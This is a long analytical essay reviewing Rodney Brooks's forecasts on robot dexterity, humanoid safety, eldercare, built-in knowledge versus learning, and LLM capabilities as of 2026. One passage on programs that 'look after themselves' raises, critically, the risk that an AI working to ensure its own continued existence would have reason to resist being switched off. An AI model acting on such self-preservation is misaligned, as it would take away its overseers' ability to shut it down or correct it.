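The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman did light the match, and a reader pointed out in the comments that a person who loses a sense she has always relied on may do worse than a system that learned without it. Brooks's plastic grabber also weakens his argument, since its tips have no sense of touch, although the user still feels some force through the handle. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is clearly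 different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

Language models are a more serious problem for his case. Skeptics long argued that a machine could not master language from text alone, because words refer to things in the world. Brooks admits that LLMs managed without the grounding everyone had expected them to need. One reader suggested that enough video might make up for the lack of touch in the same way, but also noted that the internet already held the text, while no collection of that size exists for handling objects.

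Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on a training method that does work. A person steers a robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Judging from videos, Holson estimates that the resulting robots are accurate to within one to three centimeters. That is good enough for folding towels, where the robot can also see whether its grip is right.

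Several roboticists objected to the essay. Chris Paxton, who works on AI and robotics, wrote that he disagreed with it. In a New York Times profile of Brooks, which also ran in Deccan Herald as *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, denies that a general-purpose robot needs human-level dexterity to be worth having. He is right about many warehouse jobs, since a robot that can't tie shoelaces can still move boxes. His point applies less to eldercare, where delicate handling is most of the job. He has also said that Agility is still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

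Other researchers propose adding touch sensors to the robots, or recording what a robot senses while a person steers it. Brooks praises an MIT project of this kind, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches. So Brooks accepts that robots might learn dexterity from data, but not from ordinary video alone.

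Brooks has a commercial interest in this dispute. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) describes Carter, a wheeled robot cart from Robust AI, which Brooks co-founded. Carter works beside people in warehouses and factories, and they can push it aside with one hand. Brooks says investors have asked him why he bothers with wheels if humanoids will take over most jobs within two years. His company benefits if investors come to share his doubts about humanoids. The companies he criticizes have billions of dollars staked on the opposite view.

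### Falls, remote control and reliability

Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a full-sized humanoid robot while it walks. Today's walking humanoids keep their balance by driving their motors hard whenever they start to tip. If one falls anyway, its legs can swing out with that energy and hit someone nearby. The danger increases with size because mass grows with the cube of height. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has 2³ = 8 times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs eight times the energy to balance. It also falls twice as far, so its fall releases sixteen times the energy.

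Many manufacturers are now introducing lighter robots. Brooks points out that these are too weak to support an old person, so a robot that is safe to stand beside may be no use for getting that person out of bed.

Some people don't think the danger is inherent to humanoids. Aaron Prather of the standards organization ASTM International says humanoids need clear guidelines, especially in homes. A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility gave Brooks a 24-month timeline for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure and work among people in industry. Brooks told the commenter not to expect one that soon.

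It is also hard to tell from a video how much a robot is doing by itself. The company 1X offered a $20,000 home robot for delivery in 2026, but planned to have its own staff control it remotely for some tasks while it learned them. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoid makers show videos of robots handling objects independently, while every live demonstration relies on a remote operator. He says Carter needs no remote staff, though moving a cart around a warehouse is much easier than doing laundry.

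Robotics has moved quickly since Brooks's essay. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) reported in November that general-purpose AI models now show an astonishing ability to run robots. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and projections for 2026 are around 82,000. These figures don't measure how much useful work the robots do. Rachman and colleagues still call the more versatile robots "glitchy" and say mechanical hands fall far short of human ones.

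They also explain why a robot that nearly always works may not be good enough. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 percent of them right will make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a year at that pace, it would have to get no more than about one movement in 3.65 million wrong. In a warehouse, many of those mistakes would mean a dropped parcel, but even one mistake while the robot is holding Rodney could break his hip.

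Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, now expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years. Three years ago he would have said they would probably not arrive in his lifetime, and a year later he would have said perhaps ten years. Tan and Brooks could both be right, because robots might be common in homes by 2036 and still have poor hands.

### Furniture, repairs and maps

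A robot had already assembled some IKEA furniture by 2018, but Brooks pointed out that graduate students had worked on it for months, taken the parts out of the boxes beforehand and run the program again and again. Alexander Kleiner, who left university research for iRobot in 2014, similarly said that most published results, including his own, covered a handful of environments, while iRobot's products had to work in millions of homes.

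For the eldercare worker, Brooks divides the job into nine steps, all in a house the researchers have never seen:

1. notice that a delivery has arrived
2. get the boxes up any steps and inside
3. open them without damaging the parts
4. find the instructions and turn the pages
5. understand the instructions
6. lay out the pieces in a sensible order
7. hold two or three pieces together while joining them
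8. find the right tools
9. do the fine work with them

In 2018 no robot could do any of these under his conditions. A language model that accepts images can now attempt the fifth step and the planning for the sixth, if someone photographs the pages and the parts. Most of the other steps need a body. The fine work looks especially difficult if Holson's estimate is still about right, because a robot that can miss by one to three centimeters will struggle to fit a dowel into a hole less than a centimeter wide.

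In 2018 Brooks forecast that robots able to carry a package from a vehicle into a house would not be in use before 2028. In July 2026 he wrote that he had still seen no plausible demonstration. He also forecast that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In January 2026 he knew of no home robot that could cope with both clutter and even a single step. He does not count small four-legged robots, which scramble over obstacles well, because he considers them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful in a home.

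Progress on repairs is similarly uneven. Brooks wanted the robot to notice that the toilet won't flush, or that the power is out, and at least call the right person. In 2018 he knew of no robot that would realize the roof had blown off the house it was in. Today Rodney could describe the toilet to a chatbot, or send it a photograph, and probably get a sensible list of causes. This is progress on diagnosis, but Rodney would still have to notice the problem himself, and someone would still have to take the lid off the cistern and replace the valve.

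Brooks thought maps were the closest of his seven problems to a solution. The eldercare worker has to judge where Rodney can walk or use a wheelchair, and it should not depend on GPS, which attackers can disrupt. Brooks says Amazon's Astro robot and Matic's vacuum cleaner now navigate homes impressively, although neither can handle steps. He expected it to take longer to build systems that predict, without human help, how groups of patients and staff will move through a building.

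### Eldercare in 2026

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no robot would give old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing, using the toilet and getting out of bed, before 2028. In July 2026 he declared himself right eighteen months early. He wrote that no one had a solid demonstration, meaning "one that works again and again", of even one of these tasks. Six months earlier he had acknowledged that a few laboratories had demonstrated single tasks, especially in countries with many old people. The two statements are compatible only because he requires the robot to succeed repeatedly, which is a reasonable requirement for a machine that lifts people.

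The outlook in November was similar. Rachman and colleagues open their article with a hopeful, imagined scene in a care home in 2036, where humanoids make beds, collect laundry and hand coffee to the residents but don't lift anyone.

Brooks takes no pleasure in having been right. He had expected governments and companies to pay for the basic research as populations aged, and now thinks he was far too optimistic. He worries that most people who are now between 40 and 65 will have no one to look after them at the end of their lives. He would like engineers to give up on the human shape and build a specialized machine that can safely hold and move a frail person. He argues that a caregiver working with such a machine could do much more than one working alone.

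## Brooks's research roadmap and the success of learning from data

In the last part of his essay, Brooks tells researchers what to work on. He wants programs that exist continuously and look after their own needs, rather than run only when someone wants an answer. He also wants engineers to build in basic abilities, such as keeping track of objects and places, rather than leave everything to learning. He proposes measuring progress against children, with the goals being the eyesight of a two-year-old, the conversation of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

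Brooks's advice about building things in has fared worst so far. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that gained most of their knowledge by training on huge amounts of data, though engineers surround them with a lot of ordinary software.

### What to build in

Brooks asked people who think a network should learn everything whether they would want their payroll department to calculate their wages with a neural network that had seen millions of spreadsheets or with an actual spreadsheet. Everyone would choose the spreadsheet. But accountants use spreadsheets too, and they had to learn how. The example shows only that an intelligent system needs access to exact calculation, not that engineers must build the calculation into it.

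Color constancy, which animals owe to evolution, is a better example. Brooks thinks engineers would make faster progress by building in such abilities than by waiting for a network to discover them. He cites a fuller list from Gary Marcus, who had proposed ten things to build in. They include the difference between a type and a token (such as cats in general and one particular cat), cause and effect, weighing costs against benefits, and affordances, or what one can do with an object, such as sit on a rock.

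Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, sums up the dispute with the formula cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. Someone who believes in a blank slate sets r and k to zero, keeps a as small as possible and leaves the rest to e. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, came close to that position in a debate with Marcus in October 2017, when he suggested that none of the ten items needed to be innate. A system with no starting assumptions has no basis for generalizing from its examples to new cases, so a can't be exactly zero, and the disagreement is about how much to add.

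Marcus's test case was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its developers said it started from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that they had given it the rules, the structure of the board, and tree search, which tries out possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on the results. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games had neither rules nor tree search, and Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go. In late 2019 DeepMind announced MuZero, which played Go just as well without being given the rules. Marcus's argument still partly held, because MuZero's developers had built in the tree search.

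### The bitter lesson and the better one

The best-known case against building knowledge into AI systems came from Rich Sutton, who had spent decades on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the field's history that researchers repeatedly build in their own knowledge, which always helps at first and satisfies them. In the long run, progress levels off, and the added knowledge can even get in the way. Breakthroughs then come from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. Sutton attributed this pattern to computing getting exponentially cheaper, so that methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that can't.

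Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In the 1970s, statistical methods won a speech recognition competition against systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to build in concepts of space, objects or symmetry. Several of these concepts are on Marcus's list.

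A week later Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied with six objections. Four of them amount to saying that the human work had only moved somewhere else:

- People designed convolutional networks, then the standard kind for images, so that a cat counts as a cat anywhere in the picture. Making a network learn this as well would multiply the computing cost many times over.
- Networks lacked color constancy, and anyone who tried to fix this with a huge labelled training set would be putting human knowledge into the labels.
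- Most problems needed a person to design a suitable network and training method.
- Engineers were designing special chips around particular networks, so a new problem would mean new hardware.

The other two concern resources. A person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs billions, and only very large companies could pay for so much training. Chips were also improving more slowly, and the computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. A reader replied that a person takes about 10,000 hours to master a skill, which at 20 watts comes to 200 kilowatt-hours. The car's computers would use that much in 80 hours, so the totals might not be so different. Brooks answered that it takes 10,000 hours to become an expert pianist or programmer, whereas children learn many concepts in seconds.

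Language models have weakened the objections about human work. They can learn from ordinary text without labels, because the next word in the text is the right answer. People still write sample answers and grade the model's replies later in training, but there is far less human work per example. Engineers also no longer need a new design for each problem. They use the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, for images and robot movements too. In 2020 Google researchers ran an experiment close to the one Brooks had dismissed as too expensive. They showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough pictures.

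Brooks was right that training would be expensive but wrong about what would follow. By January 2026 he put the cost of training a new model in the billions of dollars, which universities can't match. He had called this "not a sustainable model for getting further in intelligent systems", but companies got much further by paying for it, and they bought more chips when single chips improved more slowly.

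Sutton and Brooks are partly addressing different questions. Sutton compares ways of directing research effort over decades, and he never denies that people have to design the learning methods. Brooks adds up everything that one system requires now. They do disagree about whether engineers should build in knowledge of objects, space and so on by hand, and the success of language models supports Sutton on that point.

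Brooks still makes this argument. Some companies want robots and other AI agents to have a world model, an internal model of how things around them behave, and plan to train one by having agents play video games. Brooks calls this "wacky", because the games already contain a geometric model and a small physics engine, and one could just read the source code. His objection is fair if the goal is to reproduce the game, but a method meant to work later in the real world will have no source code to read there.

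### Words that go back in

Brooks wrote in Part I that there was no way to feed a neural network's symbols back into it. This was true of networks that label pictures, but already false of the program behind his Frisbee example, which wrote its caption one word at a time and used each word as input for the next. The caption was too short for this feedback to achieve much.

An LLM does the same thing over thousands of words, which lets it work in steps. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68. It reads both results before producing the next piece of text, so it only has to add them to get 408. Without the written steps, it would have to work out the answer inside the network in one go. The written steps do much of what symbols do in Brooks's account of symbolic AI.

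A model can also use other programs by writing a request to a calculator or a few lines of code, which ordinary software runs before adding the result to the text. So a chatbot working on someone's wages can use a spreadsheet, as Brooks would want. Engineers built and connected the spreadsheet, but the model learned from training when to use it, so Brooks and Sutton could each cite this as support for their view.

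Brooks describes the loop correctly in his January 2026 scorecard, but he uses it to explain why LLMs make things up. He says they have learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world. In his May 2025 post *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he compares the effect to a con in which a fast talker convinces people that there is more to him than there is. He thinks people are wrong to assume that anything so fluent must be able to reason.

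Brooks describes the model's output but not the computation needed to produce it. For example, following the argument of a correct proof helps a model predict the next line. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, so models are no longer trained only to predict likely next words. Brooks is right that fluency alone would be weak evidence of reasoning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence, because a proof that only sounded right would have failed the computer check.

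### Boxing in, and running out of steam

At the start of 2023, Brooks still thought the "next big thing" he had forecast might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. This would have suited his roadmap better than LLMs did. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) nevertheless counted the arrival of LLMs as a successful prediction.

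Brooks now predicts that up to 2036 the real competition will be over mechanisms that box LLMs in, most of which nobody has invented yet. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," he writes. "Boxing things in does." He also thinks that models that can explain which data led to which output will be key to avoiding "annoying/dangerous/stupid" products. Google's Gemini already links to its sources so that users can check them, and San Francisco buses have carried advertisements for a company that promises to get your AI to behave.

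The controls clearly matter, and they are the best evidence for Brooks's view that a trained network is not enough by itself. But he underrates the training. In METR's pilot study, just giving people a newer model cut the time they needed almost in half.

On 8 November 2026, Brooks (2026) acknowledged in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* that neural networks and reinforcement learning were having "tremendous success after success". He compared them with steam power. Engineers first used steam at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines, and waited 57 years for the separate condenser that made the engine efficient enough for general use. Steam then transformed factories, railways, shipping and, from 1884, the generation of electricity. Around 1900 it stopped being the best answer to new problems. Cars came to use other engines, and steam was no use for airplanes or rockets.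 Brooks doesn't know when today's methods will reach the same point, but he wants researchers to work on a replacement now because one takes decades to develop.

That is sensible advice, and there is a financial incentive to follow it, because a cheaper way to train or run these models would save a fortune. Brooks expects several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner. The comparison with steam could also support an earlier date for human-level AI than Brooks's 2300, though. Steam dominated for nearly two hundred years, and turbines still generate much of the world's electricity. Neural networks could dominate for half as long and still get to human-level AI well before 2300. In the same essay, Brooks says he now thinks it increasingly likely that fusion power, one of the stubborn problems he listed in 2018, will become practical in the next ten to twenty years.

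### Programs that look after themselves

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Brooks remembers someone remarking that Lee was supported by a cup of coffee and AlphaGo by 200 engineers. The engineers found processors for it, managed its software, typed in Lee's moves, placed its stones on the board and restarted it when necessary. AlphaGo didn't know that it was playing a game, or that people exist. Brooks called it "a super basket case". He had more respect for the Roomba's ability to look after itself, since it finds its charger when the battery runs low and signals for help when it gets stuck.

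The comparison is a little unfair, since Lee also depended on other people, such as farmers and doctors. But Lee could take care of himself in a way that AlphaGo couldn't, and an eldercare robot would need some of that ability, as well as a memory. Brooks had predicted that a conversational agent able to carry long-term context would reach users in 2025. In January 2026 he admitted that he had been too optimistic. He wrote that an LLM has only its token buffer, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. He thinks it needs a separate memory of past events, and probably a way to keep updating the model itself.

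Chatbots can already do part of this. Since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, and coding agents keep notes in files. In both cases software puts saved text back into the model's input, while the network itself usually stays the same. A system with good notes can do a lot this way, but it can't recall anything from earlier sessions that wasn't saved.

METR's time horizons also show that agents take on much longer jobs than they used to. But even an agent that ran for days would normally be doing a job someone gave it, on computers someone else keeps running. In August 2026, Brooks treated agents mainly as an example of hype, noting that almost every AI advertisement on San Francisco's buses was now about them. His forecast about a system with the ongoing existence of a mouse remains open, and chatbots that keep notes don't seem close to settling it.

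It is also unclear how much of this people should want. Brooks asks for programs that "ensure their ongoing existence" but doesn't discuss the risk. Many AI safety researchers would worry about that goal, because a system that works to keep itself running has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A robot can find its charger without that goal, and AI systems have turned out not to need it for programming or mathematics.

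### Talking and understanding other people

The four-year-old Brooks describes can follow a conversation among several people. She knows when someone has finished speaking, and she can tell from a speaker's glance that a remark is meant for her, even if nobody says her name. She copes with background noise and unfamiliar accents. She understands half-finished sentences, hypothetical questions and nonsense talk, remembers what people said several minutes ago, and notices when someone she knows sounds different from usual. She knows when she is lying and tries to keep her voice from showing it.

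In 2018, the child was far ahead of smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo. Chatbots now easily handle incomplete sentences, hypotheticals and nonsense, and they can follow conversations much longer than a few minutes. This half of the goal looks mostly complete. The other half involves voices, faces and gaze, which typed text lacks. A fair test would be whether a machine at a noisy family dinner could speak at the right times.

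For the eight-year-old, Brooks uses a classic experiment called the false-belief task. A person sees a toy elephant in Box A and nothing in Box B, then leaves the room. While a child watches, the experimenter moves the elephant to Box B. When the experimenter asks where the elephant is now, the child says Box B. The experimenter then asks where the person will look for it on coming back. A young child who can't yet separate her own knowledge from someone else's says Box B, while an older one says Box A, because the person didn't see the move and still believes the elephant is there.

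Language models can answer this, but psychologists have published a vast number of such stories, so a model may just be recognizing the pattern. Changing a detail helps check for this. If the boxes are made of glass, for example, the person will see the elephant on walking in and go straight to Box B. The psychologist Tomer Ullman tried changes of this kind on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and the model often gave the answer that fitted the original story. GPT-3.5 is old by 2026 standards, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models, but they show why passing the standard version proves so little. Brooks also expects an eight-year-old to work out what people want by watching them, and to point and say "over there" when a stranger is looking for something, and neither ability can be tested with a written story.

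### Friends and appliances

Bonding with people is the last and most speculative of the seven hard problems in Part III. Brooks asks whether humans and robots can have "true empathy for each other". His main example is Kismet, a robot head that his student Cynthia Breazeal built for the doctorate she completed in 2000. Kismet moved its ears, eyelids and head to express a simple emotional state. It looked for people's eyes and responded to the tone of their voices, but it understood no English and spoke only nonsense syllables.

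A man who knew none of this sat down to talk to Kismet, and a few simple behaviors were enough to make him treat the machine as company. He adjusted his pauses to Kismet's, so that they took turns. When he said he wanted to show it his watch, he tapped the watch in front of its face, and Kismet looked because it followed simple movements. When he leaned in and it drew back, he asked whether he was too close.

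Brooks compares this with dogs. In a 2015 study by Miho Nagasawa and colleagues, a rise in the hormone oxytocin in either a dog or its owner led to more eye contact, which raised oxytocin in the other, in a feedback loop. Dogs may have taken over a mechanism that evolved for bonding with babies. Brooks thought robots could do the same, although he was quite sure that oxytocin did not rise in Kismet itself.

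People have bonded with machines more easily than Brooks expected, even with machines that have no face. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said they felt they had lost a friend, and the company soon brought it back for paying subscribers. The man with the watch shows that people can feel understood by a machine that doesn't know a word of their language, so affection for a chatbot isn't evidence that it understands other minds as well as an eight-year-old does. Whether a machine can feel anything in return is a separate question, and Brooks leaves consciousness out of the essay because, he says, nobody understands it.

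### Judging competence without a test

Brooks refuses to define any of his four goals formally. He compares them with art and pornography, which people recognize without a definition. He wants AI systems to be judged by generally informed people who have spent a long time with both the system and children of the right age. He distrusts tests because people learn to game them. The Turing test led to tournaments in which rather stupid chatbots won prizes. He doesn't want contests for the eldercare worker or the services planner either, and would let the market choose the best ones.

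The obvious objection is that nobody could ever show that a system had reached a goal like this, because a skeptic can always ask for more time with it. Brooks calls the goals "unambiguous levels of competence", but it is hard to see how they can be unambiguous if informed people disagree, as they do about LLMs after years of daily use. Brooks also argues, in what he calls his first law of AI, that people who see a machine do one task well wildly overestimate what else it can do. His judges would be prone to the same mistake, and Kismet suggests that time spent with a friendly machine might not correct it.

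Brooks is right that a fixed exam soon stops measuring what it was meant to. But he lists contests run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, among the work real researchers were doing while others pursued the Turing test, and he says one of them led directly to the work on self-driving cars. A contest with a hard physical task seems to hold up better than one that rewards fooling a judge. For language and social understanding, researchers could write new questions each year, keep them secret, and give them to both children and machines. This would still measure performance, in Brooks's terms. But if a system kept up with eight-year-olds year after year on stories it had never seen, his informed judges would have much less to argue about.
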